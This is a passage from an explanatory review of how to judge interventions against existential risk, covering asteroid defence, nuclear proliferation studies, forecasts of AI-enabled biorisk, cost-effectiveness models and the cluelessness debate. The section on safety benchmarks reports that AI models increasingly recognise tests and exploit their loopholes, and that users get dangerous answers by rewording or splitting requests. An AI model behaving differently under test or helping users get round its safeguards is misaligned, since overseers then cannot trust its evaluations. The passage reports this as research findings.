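If the chance of such an event is a constant r per year, the difference lasts 1/r years on average. (Thorstad's r is per century.) Tarsney assumes a constant rate only after the next thousand years, so his model allows for a time of perils before then.

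He then compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent pandemics, which would very slightly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the highest yearly rates of nullifying events at which the research is still the better choice.

| Assumption about the future | Highest yearly rate | Average duration at that rate |
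|---|---|---|
| People settle other star systems | 0.000135 | about 7,400 years |
| People stay on Earth, cautious assumptions | 0.000000012 | about 83 million years |
| People stay on Earth, more generous assumptions | 0.006 | about 170 years |

Space settlement makes such a difference because it lets the value of civilisation grow with the cube of time. Halving the rate of nullifying events roughly doubles the total value of a civilisation that stays the same size, but increases the total value of one that grows this way about sixteenfold. The generous assumptions in the last row are that the research cuts near-term existential risk by at least one in ten billion, and that each future period is worth at least a hundred times as much as the present one.

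Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is towards the high end of plausible rates, so the research is probably worth more than the public health programme if people settle space. If they stay on Earth, it is worth less on his cautious assumptions. Taking account of uncertainty makes the research look much better. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle space, a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events are very rare, and a one in a million chance that each star would support a vast population. The research is then worth over a hundred billion times as much as the programme. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of about one in a trillion, if these chances are independent. People who don't want to base decisions on such remote possibilities can reasonably reject the result.

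Positive nullifying events also affect much more ordinary interventions. A safety technique that another laboratory would have discovered two years later makes a difference only for those two years, even if people keep using it for much longer. Those two years could still be decisive if they fall during the most dangerous period.

### What a lasting gain requires

A temporary intervention can leave a lasting gain if it prevents risk rather than postponing it, and if the hazard rate eventually falls for whatever reason. If the rate will not fall by itself, the intervention has to help bring it down and keep it down, so it must outlast the people who started it.

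Few protections last without upkeep. An underground refuge needs new crews and filters, and a treaty needs continued support from its member governments. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their land-based medium-range nuclear missiles, but the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The eradication of smallpox has held up much better. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and because the virus infects only humans, it can't return from animals. But countries then stopped vaccinating against it, so most people alive today have no immunity. If someone released the virus from a laboratory now, it would probably spread faster than it would have in 1970.

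Knowledge is easier to maintain than an institution, and other people can build on it, but it protects later generations only if it still applies to their technology. In Gan's model, doing safety research first becomes less attractive if findings about early systems are less useful for later ones. For example, techniques for controlling today's AI could be of little use with a very different kind of AI.

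Protection can last longer if it is harder to reverse, for example through a treaty with no right of withdrawal or a world authority that nobody can remove. But this helps only if the measure was right. A permanent ban on powerful rockets would prevent anyone from steering an asteroid into Earth, but it would also leave people unable to deflect one that was already on course to hit.

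## What evidence exists on whether interventions work

Asteroid defence has the best evidence of any intervention against existential risk, because astronomers can count the asteroids and engineers have moved one in a test. For nuclear weapons, researchers have to compare the histories of different countries. For engineered pandemics and AI, researchers mostly ask experts for forecasts, build models from such guesses, or measure something they hope correlates with safety.

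### The search for asteroids

In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe. Surveys had nearly met that goal by 2009, according to the *LSST Science Book, Version 2.0* (2009), and have since passed it. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across will hit Earth at 1 in 6,000 for an average century but only 1 in 120,000 for the next one, because astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids and none of those was going to hit.

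The asteroid search lowered the estimated risk of an impact twentyfold by showing that people had been in less danger than they feared. The asteroids it found would have missed Earth this century even if nobody had looked. The search could prevent an impact only if it found an asteroid on course for Earth and someone then stopped it. The money was still well spent, because nobody could have known beforehand that there was no such asteroid to find.

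Astronomers know less about smaller asteroids. In 2005 the US Congress called for 90% of those more than 140 metres across to be found by 2020. Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, estimated that surveys had found about 38%. They expected the figure to reach 76% after NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, had operated for five years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) counts 11,186 discoveries and cites estimates that between 47% and a little over 55% have been found. The estimates probably differ partly because astronomers usually infer an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a dark asteroid is larger than it looks.

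The same paper estimates how often these asteroids hit Earth. In a simulation of five million near-Earth objects, three struck the planet, which implies one impact about every 11,000 years. Two strikes would have implied one every 17,000 years, and four, one every 8,000. So even the best-understood risk in the field is uncertain by a factor of about two. If surveys have found half of the asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, they have "retired" roughly half of the estimated risk for as far ahead as astronomers can predict the orbits. An asteroid of this size would devastate a city or region but wouldn't threaten humanity's survival.

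### The DART test

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres across that circles the asteroid Didymos. Hitting a moon made the result easy to measure, because telescopes on Earth could time its orbit before and after. NASA required the orbital period to change by at least 73 seconds, according to *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022). If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft, its orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, reported that two independent methods both showed it had become 33 minutes shorter, give or take one minute.

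The extra push came from debris, which flew off the asteroid and drove it the other way like exhaust from a rocket. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) measures this with a number called β:

β = momentum the asteroid gained ÷ momentum the spacecraft brought

β is the momentum Dimorphos gained divided by the momentum the DART spacecraft delivered, both measured along the direction of the debris. If β is near 1, the debris added almost nothing, and if it is above 2, the debris pushed harder than the spacecraft did. For Dimorphos, β was between about 2.2 and 4.9. The range is wide because DART didn't measure the asteroid's density. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System Before and After the DART Impact* (2025) says Hera, a European spacecraft that left for Didymos in 2024, should provide better figures.

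DART changed the speed of the asteroid moon Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change to an asteroid orbiting the Sun would shift its position by roughly 250 kilometres a year, so it would take about 25 years to turn a direct hit on Earth into a miss. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos. DART therefore showed that people can deflect a small asteroid if they find it decades ahead, but whether they can deflect one large enough to cause extinction remains untested. The mission also couldn't test Sagan and Ostro's fear that somebody would misuse the technology.

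Evidence this good is rare because asteroids are unusually easy to study. Craters and sky surveys show how often they hit. Asteroids also don't react to defences, whereas terrorists may find ways around them and other people may take more risks because they exist. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that even undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", with orbits much like those of the asteroids already catalogued. Nobody can assume that the next engineered virus will resemble known ones.

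### Atoms for Peace

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the Atoms for Peace programme. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, and in return they would accept controls meant to keep it out of weapons. Canada, the Soviet Union and others also supplied reactors and training. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

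*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested whether India was typical, using data on more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share civilian nuclear technology. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists. If the help caused the difference, Atoms for Peace had the opposite of its intended effect.

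In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear power stations. He compared how often countries with and without them began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. The last column below is calculated from his rates and the number of years he observed.

| Group of countries | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Programmes started |
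|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |

Nuclear power stations appear to reduce proliferation slightly if only finished reactors are counted, and to increase it if unfinished ones are included. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Miller also ran nine versions of the analysis, most of which adjusted for a country's wealth and industry or for its politics and security. There was no significant effect in any of them, though in seven the estimated effect was a reduction in proliferation. In a version that counted unfinished reactors and adjusted for industry and wealth, a power programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, while an industrial base multiplied them by seven.

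Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. With only 15 programmes to explain, they would probably fail to detect a moderate effect in either direction. The tests are better evidence against the old belief that power stations make nuclear weapons programmes much more likely.

His explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb easier to build but harder to hide. Among countries seeking weapons, American intelligence underestimated progress in 15% of its assessments of those with a power programme and 52% of its assessments of those without one. It overestimated the first group far more often, though, so its assessments of them were no more accurate overall. The United States also imposed sanctions on countries with power programmes in 29% of the years in which they sought weapons, compared with 9% for those without. A country that relies on imported fuel and parts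 for its electricity has a lot to lose from sanctions.

The two studies differ partly because they count different things. Fuhrmann included research reactors, training and agreements that led to nothing. More than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power station. Miller's definition of a power programme excludes research reactors, so the reactor that made India's plutonium counts in Fuhrmann's study but not in Miller's. Both could be right if training and research reactors helped to spread weapons and power stations mostly didn't.

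Fuhrmann's result may also reflect which countries received nuclear help. Another of his studies found that supplier countries favour their allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. An enemy's enemy is often in a dangerous region and might have wanted a bomb anyway. A government that secretly wants a bomb also has more reason to sign an agreement. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, but not for secret intentions.

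Neither study shows whether the world would have been safer without Atoms for Peace, because both compare countries in a world that had it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower proposed in the same speech, also inspects reactors in countries that might have built them without help. Comparing recipients with other countries misses that benefit. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* similarly questions whether statistics can isolate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect at all. Hoffman and colleagues' work on treaties has the same weakness, since governments may sign treaties that require what they already intend to do.

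Even a perfect study of proliferation would not measure the effect on existential risk, because it would leave open how much each additional nuclear state raises the chance of nuclear war and how likely such a war is to end civilisation permanently.

### Forecasts of what a policy would do

When an intervention has no track record to study, researchers ask people to predict its effects. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and how six policies would change that risk. The median expert expected all six together to halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected a 42% reduction.

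One of the two favourite policies was a secure communications network that would let the leaders of nuclear states talk during a crisis. The table gives the median answers about it, and the last row shows their product.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Relative cut in that chance from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that states set up the network | 15% | 10% |
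| The same, if somebody spends $500 million on getting it adopted | 25% | 18% |
| Reduction in risk from the $500 million | 0.125 points | 0.012 points |

Multiplying medians is crude, but the last row shows how much the result depends on whose forecasts are used. Assuming 10 million deaths per catastrophe, the cost per life saved would be about $40,000 using the experts' figures and $420,000 using the superforecasters'. Both are far below the $10 million that American agencies will pay to prevent a death, so the spending looks worthwhile whichever group is right.

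These forecasts don't prove that the network would work, because a world that sets one up may differ in other ways. Suppose the risk is 2% if the nuclear powers get on well and 8% if they don't, and each is equally likely. If they set up a network only when they get on well, the risk is 5% overall but 2% in a world with a network, even if the network does nothing. The survey measured the change in risk "conditional on policy implementation", so some participants may have included such differences in their answers.

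Forecasts are more dependable as a record of what people disagree about. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which experts and forecasters estimated the chance of escalation in hypothetical crises, partly so that the organisers could find out why participants disagreed.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Many people fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on this danger and found it new, often speculative, and limited in its methods. Seven months later Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published the largest survey of experts on the subject. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

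The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. About 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then revised their estimates to account for 13 possible advances in AI and for several safeguards.

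| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI does as well as the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA sales | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI added, but they are demanding. Developers would have to keep the leading models closed, so that nobody outside the company could copy them and remove their protections, and would have to stop users from persuading the models to ignore those protections. In the major economies, companies that make DNA to order would have to screen both orders and customers, and Harvard's Belfer Center points out that American rules don't yet bind all private suppliers.

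Nobody has tested the forecast about safeguards, but two other kinds of forecast about AI and biology can now be compared with what happened. Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the participants' other answers were right, the yearly risk had already risen well above 0.3%.

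The later test had the opposite result. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the sort of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned them to a group that could use only the internet or one that could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. About five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with about four in the AI group (5.2%).

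Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% for superforecasters. After they learned the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

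Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial is strong evidence about the novices and models it tested, but so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Newer models are also more capable than those tested. The forecasters said they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

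Someone who is right about novices in a laboratory may still be wrong about safeguards, which depend on whether companies comply and whether attackers find another route. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far smaller than COVID-19, which killed millions and did not come close to causing human extinction.

### Rethink Priorities' estimates of failure and harm

Cost-effectiveness models combine guesses like these into one figure. Rethink Priorities built its model to compare projects on existential risk with those on global health and animal welfare. The model's results for existential risk depend heavily on how likely a project is to have no effect, how likely an effect is to be harmful, and how large the harm would be.

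For one AI project, the inputs were a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70% chance that it was good and a 30% chance that it was bad. A bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. On average, the project then achieves the following share of what it would achieve if it worked:

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.6%

Changing the inputs shows which ones matter. Each figure below is again a share of what the project would achieve if it worked, and a negative figure means the project raises risk on average.

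| Chance that an effect is good | Harm 30% as large as the benefit | Harm equally large | Harm three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 1.1% | −0.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 0 | −2.7% |

The chance of no effect, like the chance that a treaty is adopted, changes the size of the result but not its sign. If the chance of no effect fell from 97.3% to 90%, every figure in the table would be 3.7 times as large. A donor can accept a project that will almost certainly do nothing, as long as it is cheap and its rare effects are mostly good.

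Some donors also mind causing harm more than they value preventing it. Nearly all of the model's settings for different kinds of risk aversion made the estimate for this project negative. In the simplified calculation above, the result becomes negative if a harm counts about eight times as much as an equal benefit.

The 97.3% figure is more precise than the evidence supports, because nobody has followed a large sample of AI projects and counted how many had no effect. The model also includes only the direct effects of spending, so users have to account for indirect effects, such as rivals speeding up or the public becoming complacent, when they choose the probability of harm. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* acknowledges that it is hard to have much confidence in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk, since nobody has much confidence in any particular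 scenario. Estimates about the distant future are more uncertain still, so a careful reasoner may give them less weight.

Assumptions unrelated to the project can also change the result. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) applied standard models of population growth and found that other interventions could also have lasting benefits, large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

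### Safety benchmarks

AI developers can't measure how much a technique lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so they often measure how their models score on standard tests, called benchmarks. These scores may have nothing to do with existential risk, or even with safety more broadly.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests of ability don't. It scored dozens of language models on general capability, using tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely those scores correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and the amount of computing power used in training, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on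 safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

A benchmark closely linked with capability can still be accurate, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the reason. But developers were going to build more capable models anyway, so the score would have risen without any safety research, and the improvement is no evidence that the research worked. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on goals that general progress alone doesn't achieve. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, but they looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

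The models in that study are long out of date, and a newer problem has made benchmarks harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A good score may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. Ren and colleagues' remedy doesn't solve this problem, because a benchmark can be quite separate from capability and still be easy for a model to recognise as a test.

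The 2026 report finds that users have a harder time getting dangerous answers out of the leading models than they used to, but can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. It recommends using several safeguards together, so that one can catch what another misses. It also says that there is little evidence on how well many safeguards work outside the laboratory. This is partly because AI companies hold most of the records of attempted misuse.

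Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and similar systems from large companies. Biologists also use specialised AI tools that anyone can download, and researchers have already used such tools to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The think tank BISI concludes in its commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards on the leading companies' models are unlikely to reduce the risk from tools already in circulation. Even if a company showed that its own filters stop every dangerous request, the risk of an engineered pandemic might therefore hardly change.

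## Whether the direction of the effect can be known

The evidence about interventions mostly concerns early steps, so anyone estimating the effect on existential risk has to guess the rest, including whether the intervention lowers or raises risk. Some philosophers think that people have no good basis even for that guess when an intervention is large. They call this cluelessness, which means lacking sufficient grounds to say whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative.

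Cluelessness is different from ordinary uncertainty. If a treaty has a 50% chance of working and a 10% chance of backfiring, someone who accepts those figures and knows the size of each effect can work out whether it lowers risk on average. Someone who is clueless can't settle on figures precise enough to tell whether the treaty raises or lowers risk on average.

### Simple and complex cases

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can have effects like this. A driver who stops for a pedestrian delays the cars behind by a few seconds. Some of those drivers then conceive at a slightly different moment and so have different children, who affect everyone after them. These effects are far larger than the minute the pedestrian saves, and nobody can foresee them.

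Greaves argued in a 2016 paper that such cases, which she calls simple, are not a serious problem. The driver has no more reason to think that stopping will lead to a future tyrant than that driving on will. The unknown effects plausibly cancel out on average, so the driver can decide based on the pedestrian's minute alone.

In a complex case, there are systematic reasons to expect large effects in one direction and others to expect large effects in the opposite direction. For example, bed nets save children from malaria, which also changes the size of the population, and this could help or harm later generations. Researchers can describe these possible effects but can't easily compare them, and that difficulty doesn't mean the effects cancel out.

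Many interventions against existential risk are complex cases. *Quotes*, a forum post on how AI safety work can backfire, includes a November 2025 interview with Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. She said that having only a few AI developers would make it easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, but would also leave a few people in control of an extremely powerful technology. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

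Suppose that limiting the number of developers would halve the chance of losing control but add a 1% chance of permanent tyranny (both figures are invented). Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1 in 2 would expect existential risk to fall by 24 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would expect existential risk to rise by almost one point. The policy breaks even at a 2% chance of losing control, so someone who can't say whether the chance is above or below 2% can't say whether the policy would raise or lower existential risk.

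### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni made a detailed case for cluelessness in a 2025 series of forum posts, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated it as three premises. He writes about impartial altruism, which means caring equally about everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have not thought of many of the possibilities that matter. They know others only by a vague label, such as "AI takes over", which covers futures of very different value.
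2. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes. With a vague and incomplete list of outcomes, there are many reasonable ways to fill in the details, and choosing one would be arbitrary. The expected value should therefore be an interval that includes all the resulting averages.
3. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable way of filling in the details.
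4. For large-scale interventions, the interval includes both positive and negative values.
5. Impartial concern alone therefore gives no reason to prefer acting to not acting.

The invented treaty that lowered risk by 0.02 percentage points on average can illustrate the intervals. Suppose people can only narrow its chance of backfiring to a range, and its other figures stay the same.

| Reasonable range for the chance of a backfire | Net reduction in risk | Does the treaty lower risk on average? |
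|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.02 to 0.03 points | Yes |
| 5% to 40% | −0.04 to 0.03 points | No answer |

The treaty might turn out badly in either row, but only in the second is it unclear whether its average effect is good or bad. If a new clause made the treaty better by 0.005 points, the second interval would run from −0.035 to 0.035. Someone who thought the treaty's benefits and harms balanced exactly would now favour it, but someone with the wide interval still couldn't tell whether it was good on average.

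DiGiovanni gives several reasons to expect wide intervals. The considerations people know about are a biased sample, because people notice what interests them and what their colleagues discuss, and nobody knows the overall direction of the bias. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much, because even ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, each still too vague to value precisely.

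He also points to past mistakes. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss how someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked the value of science. More recently, warnings about AI probably seemed sure to do good until they helped inspire people to found AI laboratories. People who have found many such considerations should expect to have missed others.

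People can still decide whether to eat a sandwich, because they understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many before. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that nothing matters, and people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate. His argument doesn't favour inaction either, because, as *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* points out, doing nothing is also a choice.

### Whether risk falls and whether survival is good

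DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. He guesses how this work would change the chances of four futures, in which lasting control goes to a rogue AI, benevolent people, malevolent people, or none of these. The last includes wars that destroy civilisation. He multiplies each change by the value of that future, on a scale where a future under a rogue AI is worth between 0 and 1. Three pairs of estimates show how the sign of the result can change.

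| What differs within the pair | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent people is worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The work lowers that chance by 0.2 points, which go to benevolent people, or mostly to other futures | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

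In both estimates of the first pair, AI control reduces the chance of a rogue AI future by two points. Its estimated value changes sign only because, in the second, a future under benevolent people is worth less than one under a rogue AI. Some people similarly think that human survival would be bad, for example because future suffering would outweigh future happiness. If they are right, reducing the risk of extinction is less valuable or even harmful, but the risk has still fallen.

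The other two pairs do concern whether risk falls, but DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses. His estimate of how AI control changes the chance of a rogue AI future runs from a two-point reduction to a one-point increase. Ranges this wide will almost always produce results of both signs, and the calculation can't show that a reasonable person has to include the possibility of an increase.

### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

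In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the distant future matter most in today's most important decisions. They accept that people may be unable to choose one probability, but they don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would imply that $100 spent on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives on average.

Greaves and MacAskill's claim would mean that AI work saves one life for every $100,000 on average. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so the claim isn't enough by itself to show that AI work is the better choice, but it does rule out a negative average effect. If reasonable estimates ran from one life to a million lives saved per $1,000, the interval would be enormous, but AI work would still do better than bed nets at every point in it.

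DiGiovanni replies that they understate how badly an intervention can backfire. Pointing to the huge number of future lives doesn't refute this, because that number multiplies harms as well as benefits. If the future could hold 10^16 lives and $100 changes the chance of survival by one in 10^15, the expected effect is ten lives gained if the chance rises or ten lost if it falls.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a reasonable person could think that spending on AI risk raises the risk on average. There is evidence that some efforts have raised it, such as the founding of laboratories out of concern for safety, but these may not represent the whole field. A donor also doesn't have to fund the average project.

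### Acting on a best guess

Other critics reject intervals and think people should act on a single best estimate, even if they can't fully justify it. Michael Dickens, who wrote one of the 2026 replies to DiGiovanni, imagines that Alice has two piles of objects he can't see. He has some weak reasons to think the left pile is heavier and others that favor the right. He finds it natural to expect the piles to balance on average, and he treats unknown effects on the future the same way. MacAskill has also said that unforeseeable effects cancel out, but he was talking about changes in who gets born, which are Greaves's simple case.

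A commenter asked Dickens to imagine that the wind blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If he thinks the piles are equally likely to be heavier, the dust should be enough to decide his bet. In a similar example from DiGiovanni, someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower risk learns that an open letter calling for one has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. DiGiovanni thinks this person still can't tell. Dickens thinks they have learned something, and that a few signatures can be enough to decide the question for someone who was exactly undecided, though the person will probably change their mind again after more thought.

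Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons they cannot explain. Mathematicians often sense that a statement is true long before anyone proves it. But they eventually find out which of their hunches were right, and people guessing about the distant future get no such feedback.

Forecasting provides stronger support for best guesses. Superforecasters do better than chance on political questions without considering everything that might happen, and Dickens sees no clear line between those and questions about the far future. DiGiovanni replies that political events depend on fairly familiar forces, while the effects of an AI policy may depend on machines unlike any that exist. He also notes that superforecasters still disagree enormously about AI risk after long debate.

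People can disagree about the size of a risk but agree on which interventions reduce it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear study, the median expert and the median superforecaster differed fivefold on the chance of a catastrophe, but both expected six policies together to roughly halve it. They could both be making the same mistake.

A more technical objection is that people who refuse to compare options can lose money for nothing. Suppose a foundation can't compare a $1 million treaty campaign with a vaccine project. It trades the campaign for the vaccine project, then trades the vaccine project for the same campaign with only $900,000. Neither trade seemed to make things worse, yet the foundation is $100,000 poorer. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes people must judge each choice separately, when a foundation that remembers the first trade can refuse the second.

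### Where imprecision should begin

If unawareness makes large-scale choices impossible to compare, it might seem to do the same to small ones. John Halstead raised this problem in a 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum post about another version of the argument. He wrote that similar reasoning seemed to apply to his own interests, but he wasn't going to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Dickens adds that people can't measure what they are unaware of, so they can't know that they are less unaware about sandwiches than about the distant future.

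DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree. On his view, a comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Halstead should look before he crosses under any sensible way of filling them in, whereas the conclusion about a large intervention may depend on which way is chosen.

Jim Buhler tested where the limit lies with a story about a train that stops at increasingly difficult choices. At the first stop, someone can refuse to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. At the next stops, they can prevent a superintelligent AI from attempting to do so, then leading bioengineers, and then the leaders of every nuclear state. Each attempt is more likely to fail than the one before, and the survivors of a failed attempt might be more careful afterwards. The ninth choice, whether to try to persuade the US government to take the existential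 risk from nuclear weapons more seriously, is the first that anyone is likely to face.

One of Buhler's passengers gets off well before the ninth stop but can't say exactly where the limit is, past which the direction of an effect can't be known. The story shows that it is implausible that we are clueless about every imaginable choice, but DiGiovanni never claimed that we are, and the story doesn't show that any real choice is clear enough. Still, if no one can find the limit, it is hard to be confident that every real intervention lies beyond it. For example, searching for asteroids seems much closer to the early stops than trying to change how rival governments think about AI.

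*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that the question is difficult but objects to the claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni's own position is less absolute than that claim. In August 2026 he wrote that people are probably clueless about all such choices now, but that much better evidence and theories might plausibly change this for some of them, though these seemed very hard to obtain.

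The replies by Dickens and Buhler were entries in a competition held that month by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The organisers, Aldred and Tremlett (2026), report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays, but the three judges did not significantly change their minds and withheld a prize of up to $50,000. This is weak evidence for the argument, because one judge was DiGiovanni and another was Andreas Mogensen, who had defended a version of it himself.

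Two of the winning essays accept intervals but dispute what follows from them. Magnus Vinding objects that a single dissenting estimate can block a conclusion. If 999 reasonable estimates favour a treaty and one opposes it, we couldn't conclude under DiGiovanni's rule that the treaty is better or worse, while Vinding would say that it is better to a high degree. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that anyone could define the set of reasonable estimates clearly enough to calculate that degree.

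The first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who argues that some options are worse than others even if everything else DiGiovanni says is right. Suppose a pause in AI development scores 10 on one reasonable estimate and −10 on another, and faster development scores the reverse. A third policy scores −1 on both. Neither of the first two policies beats the third on both estimates, but tossing a coin to choose between them averages 0 on both, so it beats the third. This argument wouldn't help anyone choose between a pause and faster development.

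The participants part ways on four questions.

| Question | DiGiovanni | Those who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Does an impartial choice require a reason to expect better total consequences? | Yes | Some would count only the consequences that people can weigh |
| Is one best guess justified when the possibilities are vague? | No, because any exact figure is arbitrary | Dickens would use one anyway |
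| Is the sign of every large intervention open? | Probably, at present | Greaves and MacAskill exclude work on AI risk |
| If the sign is open, are all options impossible to compare? | Yes | Thornley thinks some options are clearly worse than others |

Evidence can help most with the third question. It can also be easier to tell whether an intervention lowers the hazard rate over the next decade than whether it improves everything that follows. A study might show that DNA screening stops most dangerous orders without showing what the people it protects will do in a thousand years. The effect on cumulative risk is somewhere between the two in difficulty, because cumulative risk includes the hazard rate in every later century.

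### What practitioners think the odds are

Some people who spend their careers on existential risk are also unsure whether they do more good than harm. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, tends to think the odds of an action doing good are worse than 51 to 49. He expects people to overestimate how reliably their actions do good, and their estimates to move closer to even odds as they learn of more considerations. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work on.

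If an action has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its average benefit is only 2% of what it would be if it always did good. The figure would be 40% with the 70% chance of a good effect that Rethink Priorities assumed for its AI project, but both sets of odds are guesses.

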